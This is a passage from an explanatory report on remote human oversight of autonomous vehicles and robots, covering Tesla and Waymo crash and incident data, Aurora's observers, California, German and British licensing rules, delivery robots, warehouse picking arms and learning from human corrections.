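| Miles per crash | About 57,000 | About 83,000 |

The first column stops in January because Gioino's mileage estimate ends then. On these figures, the cars without monitors crashed about a third less often per mile. But there were so few crashes that their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third of the rate with monitors to a third above it. The mileage is also uncertain. Gioino's estimate starts from 700,000 paid miles by the end of November, which is hard to reconcile with less than 250,000 miles in Austin as of October. If the monitored cars had driven only 400,000 miles, they would have crashed once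 every 29,000 miles.

Tesla's robotaxis without safety monitors appear to have crashed less often per mile in August and September than before, though chance could explain much of the improvement. By the end of July they had driven perhaps 450,000 miles and had nine crashes, or one every 50,000 miles. In August and September they drove roughly another 1.5 million miles and had 15 crashes, or one every 100,000. These figures don't support Motorhead's argument that crashes rose faster than mileage in those two months.

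Even a perfectly measured crash rate would combine very different events. Alvarez attributes eight of the first 17 crashes to other road users, seven to contact by the automated system and two to remote drivers. One of the seven involved a dog that ran into the road. Electrek blames other drivers for two of the next four. Together, these sources attribute ten of the 21 crashes, just under half, to other road users, whereas EVwire concluded that another driver is typically responsible when a Tesla robotaxi appears in the federal reports.

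The crashes also vary in severity. A pedicab clipping the mirror of a stationary Tesla counts as one crash, and so does a car hitting a pothole at 29 mph in Dallas in September 2026. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* shows that Tesla filed the pothole crash as a minor injury with hospitalization because a passenger said they had sought medical care.

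Removing the monitor can make the injury figures look better even if the driving has not improved. No passenger was aboard in either of the two injury crashes that happened with a monitor in the car. In one, the monitor reported pain after another car hit the Tesla from behind. In the other, the fence crash, the injured person was probably also the monitor. The same collisions in an empty car would have injured nobody inside.

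The miles being compared also differ. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reported that by July Tesla's service was often limited to outlying areas, and Electrek noted that its cars did not use faster routes without someone aboard. Easier roads could account for some of the lower crash rate. The monitors must also have prevented some crashes, so the 14 in the table are only the ones they failed to stop. A fair test would run cars with and without monitors on the same streets with the same software, and count the monitors' interventions as well as the crashes.

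Comparisons with human drivers have a similar problem. Gioino calculates that Tesla's monitored robotaxis crashed four times as often as people do. That figure is probably too high, because Tesla has to report touching a kerb at 2 mph if this damages property, and few human drivers would. Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In October 2026 NHTSA began to evaluate a petition, supported by three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. In its notice, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), NHTSA estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected and lists no crashes.

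### Aurora's observers

Aurora's lorries went through these stages in a different order. The company began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, then put an observer back in the driver's seat within weeks. PACCAR, which made the lorries, had asked for the observer because they contained prototype parts. Aurora said its system did not need the observer, who was not there to drive.

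This return to an earlier stage happened because a second company had its own reasons for caution and enough influence to insist, not because a crash forced it. Tesla builds the car, writes the software and runs the service, so it has no partner who could make the same request, and a regulator would have to make it instead.

Aurora's letter to Markey in February 2026 refers to an "active fleet of driverless trucks" without mentioning the observers or saying when they will leave. "Driverless" can therefore describe a truck with a person in the driver's seat, as long as that person does not drive. Comparisons of companies' driverless miles need to account for who was in the vehicle.

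Aurora has also ruled out remote driving. Its trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration that staff or an intruder could use. Tesla's system needs protection against intruders, and staff must confirm their identity with a hardware device before they connect. Without remote driving, an Aurora truck that can't get itself out of trouble has to wait for someone to reach it. That may only be a delay for a truck parked off the motorway, but a robotaxi stuck across a city junction can hold up an ambulance.

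## How California, Germany and Britain license each stage

When Tesla began removing safety monitors from its Austin cars in January 2026, Texas did not yet require a permit for driverless cars. In California, Tesla would have needed a new permit to do this, and would have had to log test miles to get it. Germany and Britain also license driverless services, but their laws deal less with the order of the steps and more with who is responsible when nobody is at the wheel.

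| | California | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | State regulations of April 2026 | Autonomous driving law of 2021 | Automated Vehicles Act 2024, due to apply in full in 2027 |
| Who backs up a driverless car | Remote assistant or remote driver | Technical supervisor | Licensed operator |
| Must someone watch it constantly? | No | No | No, and a car that needed this would not legally be self-driving |
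| Who answers for bad driving | The permit holder | The vehicle's keeper and its insurer | The company behind the system; an insurer pays victims first |

### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) replaced most of its self-driving vehicle rules in April 2026. Companies must now go through three stages in a fixed order, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the first two in detail.

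1. **Testing with a driver.** The company first tests the car in controlled conditions that resemble the roads it will use, and shows that it could pay $5 million in damages. A test driver sits in the driver's seat, ready to take over immediately. Members of the public may ride along if they pay nothing.
2. **Driverless testing.** The company must have driven 50,000 automated miles with a test driver, throughout the operating conditions it is applying for. The car must be Level 4 or 5, and the company needs a communication link, remote staff and a plan for working with emergency crews.
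3. **Deployment.** This takes another 50,000 miles, driven without a test driver if the service will be driverless. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires that the car be unable to drive itself outside its approved operating conditions.

The required mileage is ten times higher for lorries at each stage. Every application needs a safety case, and a company that later wants to change its operating conditions generally has to drive another 25,000 test miles.

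According to a paper from the California State Assembly, 36 companies hold a permit to test with a driver, but only six have received one to test without a driver. The paper names only Waymo as currently holding a deployment permit.

These rules would make a crash like Uber's in Tempe less likely, but they would not rule it out. A test driver needs three years with a valid licence, a nearly clean record and training suited to how mature the software is. But the sections on test drivers don't require a second employee or a camera facing the driver, and they limit hours only for heavy vehicles. Vasquez, the driver in Tempe, wasn't paying attention, and a driving record doesn't measure attention. A company could cover driver attention in its safety case, but the DMV would have to notice if it was left out.

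The mileage requirement is also weak evidence of safety by itself. The average US driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, according to the figure Tesla uses. A car that crashed four times as often would have a 42% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a minor collision, and a better chance if a test driver prevented some of the crashes. The requirement does keep out companies with almost no experience, but regulators have to rely mainly on the safety case to judge whether a car is safe.

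California's DMV has broad discretion over deployment permits. Before granting one, it must give public notice and find that the company's testing shows no "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that term, according to the law firm blog Inside Global Tech.

A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. The commission (2026) explained the arrangement in a letter approving a Waymo filing in August. Its 2018 decision lets companies run pilot services without charging fares, and a later decision lets them collect fares. Companies need this permission on top of the DMV's permits, so one whose car the DMV considers ready may still be unable to charge for rides.

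### What remote staff must be able to do

California's rules define remote assistants and remote drivers much as SAE does, but make very different demands of them.

A remote driver needs an individual permit from the DMV, must have held a valid licence for three years and must meet roughly the same driving-record standard as a test driver. The company must assess the risk of fatigue and explain which tasks it will assign. A remote assistant needs training for each type of request and "a valid driver's license". The rule doesn't specify the issuing country, so Waymo's staff in the Philippines appear to qualify with a local licence.

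Both must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there, and both must obey police instructions during a traffic stop. Their employer must describe how it decides how many assistants to have available, but the rules on remote staff set no supervision ratio. They also set no maximum latency, though the company must report its average and maximum latencies in the safety case, along with tests showing that the service can cope with them. Waymo gave Markey only its median latencies.

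I think California is right not to fix a ratio, because companies would probably treat a legal limit as a target. The DMV could instead ask each company to simulate a surge like the one in the San Francisco blackout, since it must explain its staffing process.

Since July 2026, companies applying for or renewing a driverless testing permit for cars have also had to meet several emergency requirements:

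- Remote staff who know the car's situation must answer a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials within 30 seconds.
- An official standing near the car must be able to reach them within 30 seconds through a voice link.
- Remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it.
- Within two minutes of an emergency message that marks out an area, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

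During the blackout, officials could have used an area message to keep more Waymos from entering the worst districts, without waiting for the mayor to phone the company. However, the two minutes cover only sending the instruction. A car stuck in a junction, waiting for remote staff to confirm a dark traffic light, still can't leave until someone answers.

The 30-second limits apply to calls from officials, but requests from cars may wait in the queue for any length of time. Firefighters could move a car faster with an override than by calling, but the testing rules require companies to give them access to one only "if the autonomous vehicle is equipped" with it.

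Companies must now also report crashes, miles driven, system failures and "vehicle immobilizations". An immobilisation is a stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The definition therefore excludes cases where a car blocks a junction for ten minutes until a remote assistant replies, then drives off by itself. Many of the delays in the blackout were probably of this kind. A count of all stops in a traffic lane lasting more than, say, two minutes would have included them.

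Before July 2026, California police had nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law. Since then, an officer who sees a violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond.

### Going back a stage: the freeway ban

The DMV can suspend or revoke a permit, as it did with Cruise after the dragging crash. The 2026 rules also let it restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather, so it can reverse one step without shutting down the whole service. It restricted Waymo this way in November.

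KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that on 18 May 2026 Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways, and that restrictions and corrective measures followed. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to fix the problem. Then, in November, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes another car that appeared to be trying to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

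The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard". The regulations define this as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the DMV waits to finish an investigation before it acts. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions. That is true, but the definition doesn't require any, and cars entering a closed lane can endanger the workers there even if the first few miss them.

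Waymo's crash record isn't conclusive either, because its cars could have a good record overall and still pose a serious risk in one rare situation. The ban removes the cars from the roads where the DMV found the fault and leaves them on city streets, where most of the supporting evidence comes from.

The restriction applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The company therefore still seems free to test on freeways with someone in the driver's seat. It would not need a new application to do so, because California requires a company to keep its first-stage permit valid for as long as it holds a driverless testing permit.

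Waymo also stopped freeway rides elsewhere. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) notes that this was the company's second halt to freeway rides in California that year.

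The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. The first correction failed within six months, so the DMV needs better evidence this time, and ordinary test miles won't provide much. If a car met one construction closure every 5,000 miles (a rate assumed for illustration), a test of 25,000 miles, the usual figure for a change of operating conditions, would include only five encounters. Even if the cars handled all five correctly, their true failure rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1% would take about 299 encounters without a failure, or 1.5 million miles. Waymo could gather this evidence much faster by setting up closures on a test track, with varied cones, signs and lighting, and then confirming the results on real freeways with a driver aboard.

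More remote staff would not necessarily have prevented these incidents, because a car that doesn't recognise a closed lane won't request help with it.

### What disengagements can prove

For a decade, outsiders judged California's test programmes mainly by their disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or some other concern (California DMV, 2026). Test cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025.

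It is tempting to treat miles per disengagement as a score and let a company move up a stage when the score is high enough. But a disengagement depends on the driver's decision as well as the software. Take two invented companies that each drive 100,000 miles:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | 20 | 5 |
| Would have led to a crash | 2 | 4 |
| Miles per disengagement | 5,000 | 20,000 |

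Company B scores four times better, although its software would have caused twice as many crashes. Company A may tell its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, which is what we would want them to do.

A company's score also improves when the driver is inattentive. If the software makes ten dangerous mistakes and the driver notices eight, the company reports eight disengagements. If the driver notices only five, the company reports five, even though the test is more dangerous. Vasquez's inattention would have improved Uber's score this way. A company can also improve its score by testing on easier roads.

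Almost half of the 9 million miles were driverless. Nobody was at the wheel to take over on those miles, so a low count of safety-driver interventions is not evidence of how well the cars drove them.

Kyle Vogt of Cruise made some of these criticisms in a 2020 essay, *The Disengagement Myth*. He had a stake in the matter, but he was right that disengagement figures don't allow a fair comparison between companies. They are more useful within one company, if the routes and the instructions to drivers stay the same and engineers investigate each case. Waymo's simulated contacts from Phoenix are much better evidence for removing a driver than the raw disengagement count they came from.

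California now asks applicants to report system failures, crashes and hard braking, and those seeking driverless deployment must also report immobilisations. Counts of hard braking don't depend on a safety driver's judgement. But they leave out cars that fail to brake for a hazard, so Uber's software in Tempe, with its one-second delay, would have done well on this measure. Reports of system failures can also miss errors, because they cover malfunctions that keep the system from driving reliably, and a company may not notice that its software misread a scene. The DMV should read these figures together with the crash reports and be suspicious of a company whose hard braking falls while its collisions do not.

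### Germany: approve or switch off

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving allows Level 4 vehicles in ordinary traffic if each has a "technical supervisor". The supervisor must be a natural person but may work remotely. The supervisor's two main powers are to approve a manoeuvre and to deactivate the driving system.

With the unloading lorry that blocks a lane, the process would go roughly like this:

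1. The car can get past only by crossing a solid line. The law doesn't let it break a traffic rule on its own initiative, so it stops in a minimal risk condition.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor and sends the data needed to judge it.
3. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to assess the situation and passing would not endanger anyone.
4. The car carries out the manoeuvre itself. It must refuse a manoeuvre that would put people at risk and stay in a minimal risk condition instead.

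The supervisor can also switch off the system at any time, and must do so when the car signals that this is necessary. The car must then bring itself to a safe stop. It must also do this if the connection fails.

This is why the law need not require anyone to watch the car permanently. The car must detect its own limits and stop, so avoiding a collision does not depend on the supervisor's reaction time. Supervisors don't have to do the kind of watching that Mackworth's volunteers did badly after half an hour. The rule also allows one person to look after several vehicles, and few driverless services would make money otherwise.

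Shi and colleagues describe a proposed category called "remote intervention", which includes releasing a vehicle to start or continue and triggering a safe stop, but not steering. This fits part of the German supervisor's job. The supervisor also approves particular manoeuvres, which is closer to ordinary remote assistance, but never drives.

A German supervisor could have made the same mistake as Waymo's agent at the Austin school bus. But the German procedure has the advantage that the supervisor may approve only if the data allow a proper assessment. A supervisor who can't tell whether the bus's lights are flashing therefore has a legal reason to leave the car where it is.

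In Germany, the federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle, and a state authority then approves the area where it may operate, so a company can't expand into a new district with the vehicle approval alone. For trials of systems that don't yet have vehicle approval, the law requires a technical supervisor on site who monitors the vehicle the whole time. Much as in California, this constant monitoring is required for testing but not for regular operation.

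The 2022 ordinance that set out the detailed rules required supervisors to have an engineering or technician's qualification, training and a driving licence. That seems excessive for a task such as approving a path round a lorry. Practice with difficult street scenes would probably be more useful than a degree in mechanical engineering.

If the car injures someone, its keeper, usually the company that operates it, is liable without proof of fault. The victim therefore doesn't have to show whether the software or the supervisor made the mistake. The keeper must have insurance that covers this liability and also covers the supervisor.

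Remote driving falls under a separate ordinance, which took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. It allows a person at a control station to drive a car on public roads with nobody inside. The vehicle and its remote equipment need approval, and the service may run only in an approved area. The remote driver must be licensed and trained, and is legally the driver. The car must be able to stop safely by itself if the link fails.

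Vay, Hans's employer, can use these rules for cars with no automated driving system. Shi and colleagues call this continuous remote driving and distinguish it from event-based remote driving, in which a remote driver takes over an automated car for a short stretch, as in Tesla's rescues in Austin. Continuous driving needs a far better connection because the person drives at normal traffic speeds for the whole trip. A time limit is sensible because so little public evidence supports this arrangement, and the trial will be much more informative if Germany publishes the number of trips and failed connections along with the crashes.

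### Britain: a car that needs watching isn't self-driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter condition than California or Germany does. A vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it and nobody monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A Tesla with a safety monitor ready to stop it would fail this test, as would a car that relied on a remote employee with a stop button.

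The Act requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher than Waymo's human benchmark, which represents the average driver.

For each authorised vehicle, a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, takes on legal responsibility for how it drives. What happens to the person depends on the type of journey:

- **With a user-in-charge.** Someone sits where they could drive but doesn't have to watch the road. While the system drives, this person can't be prosecuted for speeding or dangerous driving. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts, and must take over after a request, in a handover like the one in UN Regulation 157. Once the time allowed for that has run out, they are responsible for the driving again.
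- **Without a user-in-charge.** A licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns. Everyone aboard is just a passenger.

Under a 2018 law, victims first claim from the vehicle's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Regulators can fine the responsible company, demand changes or withdraw its authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information is a crime, for which senior managers can also be liable. The offence is meant to deter conduct such as Cruise's incomplete account of the dragging.

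The immunity protects people from blame for neglecting a task the manufacturer told them to stop doing. It would not have helped Vasquez. Her job was to watch the road, so her car would not have counted as self-driving. A safety driver in a British trial is unprotected for the same reason.

Most of the scheme still depends on secondary regulations. The Act became law in May 2024, and the government aims to put it fully into effect in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it brought forward a permit scheme for taxi- and bus-like services to allow small driverless pilots from spring 2026. The regulations and individual licences will largely determine how many vehicles one employee may oversee and how fast operators must respond. The principle about monitoring is clear, but nobody has yet tested it against a service like Waymo's, whose staff sometimes need to keep watching a car after sending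 it somewhere unusual.

### Federal rules and the missing numbers

The US federal government issues no comparable permit. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls afterwards. The agency has long encouraged companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, which it neither approves nor comments on. It does require crash reports, which provide much of the evidence about Tesla and Waymo.

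No federal standard covered remote staff when the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published its findings on 31 March. Markey said he would soon introduce a bill to regulate the location and qualifications of remote staff, as well as latency and reporting. In a letter the same day, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate. He accepted that remote assistants "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard.

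California's rules followed four weeks later and cover part of this, mainly training and qualifications. They may not stay in force as written. Inside Global Tech reports that the California Teamsters union has promised to sue and that some state and federal politicians want to overturn them. Requirements for in-car equipment, such as a voice link, could also conflict with NHTSA's authority over vehicle design.

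Reporting seems the most valuable of the four subjects in Markey's planned bill, because neither location nor latency is likely to explain the wrong answer about the Austin school bus.

California's disengagement figures support the companies' objection that published intervention rates would be misleading. The companies could also argue that if newspapers ranked them by how rarely their cars request help, engineers would be under pressure to reduce those requests, even if that meant a car guessing how to respond to a school bus.

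Critics, including Markey in his letter, reply that secrecy leaves the public unable to tell how autonomous these cars are. Inconsistent counting is a reason for a regulator to write a common definition, as NHTSA did for crashes, not a reason to withhold the figures. I find the critics more convincing, provided that the figures go beyond a single rate. A company could report how many requests a person answered, how often the answer changed what the car did, how long the slowest 1% took, and how often the answer was wrong, none of which would reward a car for not asking for help.

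The DMV can't check a company's staffing plan without knowing how often the cars send help requests and how long each request takes, so it needs these figures even if the public never sees them.

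## Delivery robots and warehouse picking arms: remote help that also trains the robot

Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food delivery app Baemin, publishes some figures of the kind that US robotaxi companies withheld from Senator Markey. Lee (2026) reports in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* that the company's robots cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention, and that interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their initial level. One remote operator can oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three when the service began in Seoul in February 2025.

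Remote help is easier to arrange for a delivery robot than for a car, because the robot can usually stop without endangering anyone. The same is true of a warehouse picking arm, which lifts goods out of bins behind a fence. The remote worker has time to think, and a late answer mostly costs money. A company can also train the machine on each answer, as an example of what it should have done, and may need fewer answers later.

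### Slow machines on busy pavements

Woowa's newest robot weighs just under 100 kg and can travel at up to 15 km/h (Ko, 2026, *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot*). Korean rules limit heavier robots to 10 km/h (전, 2026, *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상*). At full speed, the new robot has less than half a percent of the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at 50 km/h, and even gentle braking stops it in under five metres. It could still badly hurt a small child or a frail adult.

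South Korea reduced the human cover for such robots in stages:

1. In 2021, control-centre staff still accompanied Baemin's outdoor robot on its trips in the city of Suwon, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Oh?*
2. The conditions for a public trial, set out in Smart City Korea's *Self-driving delivery robot service* (2022), required someone with a driving licence on site, whom the operator had to name as the robot's driver.
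3. Certified robots later gained the legal status of pedestrians, within limits of 500 kg and 15 km/h, according to Smart City Korea's *Autonomous Outdoor Delivery Robots* (2023).
4. Woowa began its commercial service with two or three robots per remote operator, who watched them continuously. Operators now get a specific task only when a robot needs help.

Delivery robots typically need human help at crowded crosswalks, blocked paths and construction zones, or when a dog or another obstacle suddenly appears, and the helper is sometimes a passer-by (Rojas, 2026, *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*). Researchers who studied online videos found seven pedestrians pushing a stuck robot.

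Robots do not always request help in dangerous situations. In Los Angeles, a robot belonging to Serve Robotics, a US delivery company, repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. Serve said that nobody was controlling it remotely, and that a system meant to predict pedestrians' movements and give way had instead put the robot in his path. An operator who waits for requests would probably learn of such a contact only afterwards. A robot that stops on a narrow pavement may also create a hazard by forcing a wheelchair user into the road.

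Remote help also can't set a fallen robot upright. *CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 food deliveries with each of seven navigation programs. The most successful program completed 70% of its deliveries on time with the food intact, but 20% ended in a fall or collision that would have required someone to recover the robot by hand. Commercial robots presumably do much better than these research programs, but they still need field crews. Coco Robotics, which has built more than 1,000 delivery robots, has hired a British company for battery swaps, repairs, overnight storage and emergency call-outs (Musa, 2026, *Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations*).

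A ratio of 20 robots per operator excludes these crews and shop staff. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), based on fieldwork, describes staff who load the food, enter preparation times, acknowledge arrival alerts and sort out orders that don't fit in the robot. One worker, alone at the counter, couldn't keep up. Human couriers used to share some of this work.

### What 99.2% of the distance means

The 99.2% figure comes from a company announcement and does not appear to be based on a published study. Lim (2026), in *Baemin's delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own*, also attributes it to Woowa. The figure is a share of distance, although Lee's headline presents it as a share of journeys. The difference matters because a person may help on every journey but only for a small part of the distance.

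Suppose 100 trips average 1.5 km each, or 150 km in total. The remaining 0.8% is 1,200 metres. The number of interventions this represents depends on how far the robot travels during each one:

| Distance covered per intervention | Interventions per 100 trips |
|---|---|
| 6 m | 200 |
| 12 m | 100 |
| 60 m | 20 |
| 240 m | 5 |

Twelve metres is about the width of a four-lane street. If an operator guided every robot across one such street per trip, all 100 deliveries would need human help, and the company could still truthfully report 99.2%. Rojas claims in the headline that remote staff steer the robot through "every crosswalk". Woowa has not said this, so the headline goes beyond the evidence, but the percentage doesn't disprove it.

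Help that an operator gives while the robot stands still may not count toward the share of distance driven by a human. For example, an operator might spend a minute checking that a crossing is clear, then let the robot drive itself across.

The fall in interventions per delivery is more informative, but Woowa gave it only as a ratio. An eightfold fall could mean a drop from eight interventions per delivery to one, or from two per delivery to one every four deliveries. Operators would now have four times as much work per delivery in the first case as in the second.

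### One failed grasp

A picking arm in a warehouse has a narrower job than a delivery robot. It takes one item at a time from a jumble of goods and places it on a belt or in a box. Clear plastic, floppy bags and items that lie on top of one another can all defeat it. A typical request for help goes like this:

1. **The arm fails.** A camera above the bin takes an image, the software chooses a spot for the suction cup, and the arm reaches down. A pressure sensor detects that the cup has not sealed. The arm tries again from another angle and fails again.
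2. **It pauses.** After a set number of attempts, the arm holds still above the bin and the software sends the image to a remote worker. The software may also send one before any attempt, if its confidence in the best grasp is too low.
3. **The worker marks the image.** They click on a good spot for the cup or trace the outline of one item. They may also report that the bin is empty.
4. **The arm resumes.** The software converts the click into a position in space using a depth camera, plans a path that avoids the sides of the bin, and moves the arm. A sensor then confirms whether the item came up.
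5. **The software saves the example.** It now has an image, a human answer and a result.

This is remote assistance because the arm controls its own motion throughout. Latency hardly matters, since nothing in the bin moves while the arm waits. A wrong click might make the arm drop a bottle or pick up two items at once, but the fence keeps people out of its reach. The Austin school bus case was harder because the street kept changing and a wrong answer could have hurt a child.

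FedEx began using four robotic arms with software from the Texas company Plus One Robotics at its Memphis hub in 2020. Plus One calls its remote workers "crew chiefs" and has said that one can support up to 50 robots.

That ratio works only if the arms rarely fail and the crew chief answers quickly. Suppose each arm makes 1,000 picks an hour and needs help with 1% of them. Fifty arms then send 500 requests an hour, which gives the crew chief 7.2 seconds for each, with no breaks. One click may take that long. Tracing an outline probably takes longer, and the queue would grow as it did in the San Francisco blackout. The arms also stand idle while they wait. If each of an arm's ten requests an hour takes 30 seconds to answer, the arm loses five minutes, or about 8% of its working time.

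### Shelf-stocking robots in Japan

Some robots need more help than a remote worker can give with a click. Telexistence, a Tokyo company, makes robots that restock drinks from behind the refrigerated shelves of Japanese convenience stores such as FamilyMart. When a robot drops a can, a worker in Manila may put on a virtual-reality headset and move the arm with hand controllers. Companies also use this method, called teleoperation, with humanoids.

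Rest of World, an outlet that covers technology outside the West, reported in 2025 that about 60 people in Manila looked after robots in more than 300 shops. Each worker monitored around 50 robots, and people stepped in about 4% of the time.

These figures can't all be taken at face value. If 50 robots each needed help for 4% of their working time, two would need it at any given moment, which is too many for one person. The 4% more likely refers to items, or many of the robots are idle at any one time. Telexistence has said that a robot can restock up to 1,000 drinks a day. At that rate, 4% of items would mean 40 problems a day per robot, or 2,000 for 50 robots, which is one every 43 seconds around the clock. An operator using a headset would often need longer than that to clear up a dropped can, so most of the robots probably handle far fewer drinks.

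If a robot in a shop's back room has to wait for a remote operator, the worst likely result is a gap on the shelf. Such shops are therefore a reasonable place to try teleoperation before using it anywhere a delay could injure someone.

### Why copying a person isn't enough

The simplest way to train a robot from human help is to record people doing the task and train software to copy them, a method called imitation learning. The resulting software, called a policy, picks an action for each situation.

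Training a robot only to imitate people has a well-known weakness. A skilled person guiding an arm towards a bottle keeps the gripper centred, so the recordings contain almost no examples of a gripper two centimetres too far to the left. If the robot drifts left, its training doesn't cover the situation, so its next action is more likely to be wrong, which takes it further from anything a person demonstrated.

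The expected number of wrong steps can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has *T* steps, and the policy makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each step as long as it stays in familiar situations. In the worst case, every step after a mistake is also wrong, so a mistake at the first step spoils *T* steps, one at the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is then about *εT*²/2. With 100 steps and one mistake per 1,000, that is about five wrong steps per attempt. If the robot could recover immediately from each mistake, the expected number would be *εT*, or 0.1.

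Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They called their algorithm DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The robot attempts the task with that policy and records every situation it reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes. In early rounds the expert may control some of the steps.
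3. The expert labels each recorded situation with the action they would have taken there.
4. Engineers add the new examples to all the earlier ones.
5. They train a new policy on the pooled data and return to step 2. After several rounds they keep the policy that performs best.

The third step fixes this problem because the data now include a case where the gripper has drifted two centimetres to the left, along with the instruction to move right. Pooling the data also matters, because a policy trained only on the latest corrections could lose what it learned from the original demonstrations. Ross and his colleagues proved that if the expert can recover from mistakes with little further error, the expected total error grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*². When they tested DAgger on a kart-racing video game, plain imitation kept driving off the track however much data they added, but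 after 15 rounds DAgger produced a policy that never fell off.

The original DAgger method is awkward for people because they have to give the right steering angle for a vehicle that doesn't respond to their input. In a later version, human-gated DAgger, the person takes over when the robot is about to fail, and those corrections are added to the data. Routine remote support generates this kind of data. A click on a failed grasp is even closer to the original algorithm, since it labels a situation that the arm reached by itself.

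Interventions have two weaknesses as training data. They cover only the mistakes someone noticed, so a robot that fails without requesting help gets no correction. The policy also learns wrong answers as readily as right ones. If a company trained its cars on the answer Waymo's agent gave about the Austin school bus, the cars would become more likely to pass a school bus in the same situation. The second problem is easier to fix for picking arms, because a sensor shows within a second whether the worker's grasp succeeded, and engineers can discard the failed grasps.

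### Robots that learned from corrections

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 Science Robotics paper, Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how much a robot arm could learn from human corrections. The tasks included inserting a memory module into a circuit board, fitting a timing belt and assembling furniture panels. A person watched the robot practise and took over with a hand-held controller when it started to go wrong.

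Their method also used reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries many actions and learns from whether the attempt succeeds. The researchers compared it with imitation methods, mostly human-gated DAgger, running 100 trials on most tasks. The imitation methods averaged about 50% success and the new method 100%. On the memory module task, success rose from 29% to 100%. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and by the end people had almost stopped intervening.

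DAgger did worse here, probably because it can only copy what people do. Human corrections are inconsistent, particularly when a part has to fit within a fraction of a millimetre, and a robot that only copies them can't learn which worked best. A robot that also learns from its successes can become better at the task than the people who correct it.

A perfect score in 100 trials is impressive, but by the 3/*n* rule the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. At 1,000 picks an hour, a picking arm with that failure rate would fail 30 times an hour. The robots were also tested on the same tasks they had practised, in the same laboratory, while a warehouse arm has to handle new products every week.

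Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco robotics company, tried a similar combination on longer jobs in November 2025. It trained a model called π*0.6 on demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own attempts. On the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. The gains reflect corrections and practice together, so they don't show how much the human help contributed.

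### Does the help fade?

Woowa's robotics chief, Kim Byung-oh, says the company has "gradually transferred decisions once made by people to the system". In the laboratory, people stop intervening as a robot learns one task. It is harder to show that learning has reduced interventions in a commercial service, because the intervention rate can fall for other reasons.

Woowa's change in monitoring is one such reason. An operator who watches a robot continuously can step in whenever something looks wrong, much like a cautious safety driver. Operators who get tasks only on request lose that chance, so the number of interventions may fall even if the robot drives no better. Lee reports that Woowa credits its recent gains to this change.

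Other figures suggest that the robots improved. Between March 2025 and October 2026, the average distance per order rose by 17%, while the time from dispatch to pickup fell by 17%. If the robots had instead spent longer stuck without help, deliveries should have slowed. A faster robot model introduced in August 2026 may explain part of the change.

The total number of interventions can grow even as the number per delivery falls. Woowa's robots drove 56 km in their first month and now drive more than 7,000 km a month, 125 times as far. Trips are also longer now, so the robots make about 107 times as many deliveries. Each delivery needs one-eighth as many interventions, so people now intervene roughly 13 times as often in total. Even if the first "month" was only ten days of service, the total has more than quadrupled.

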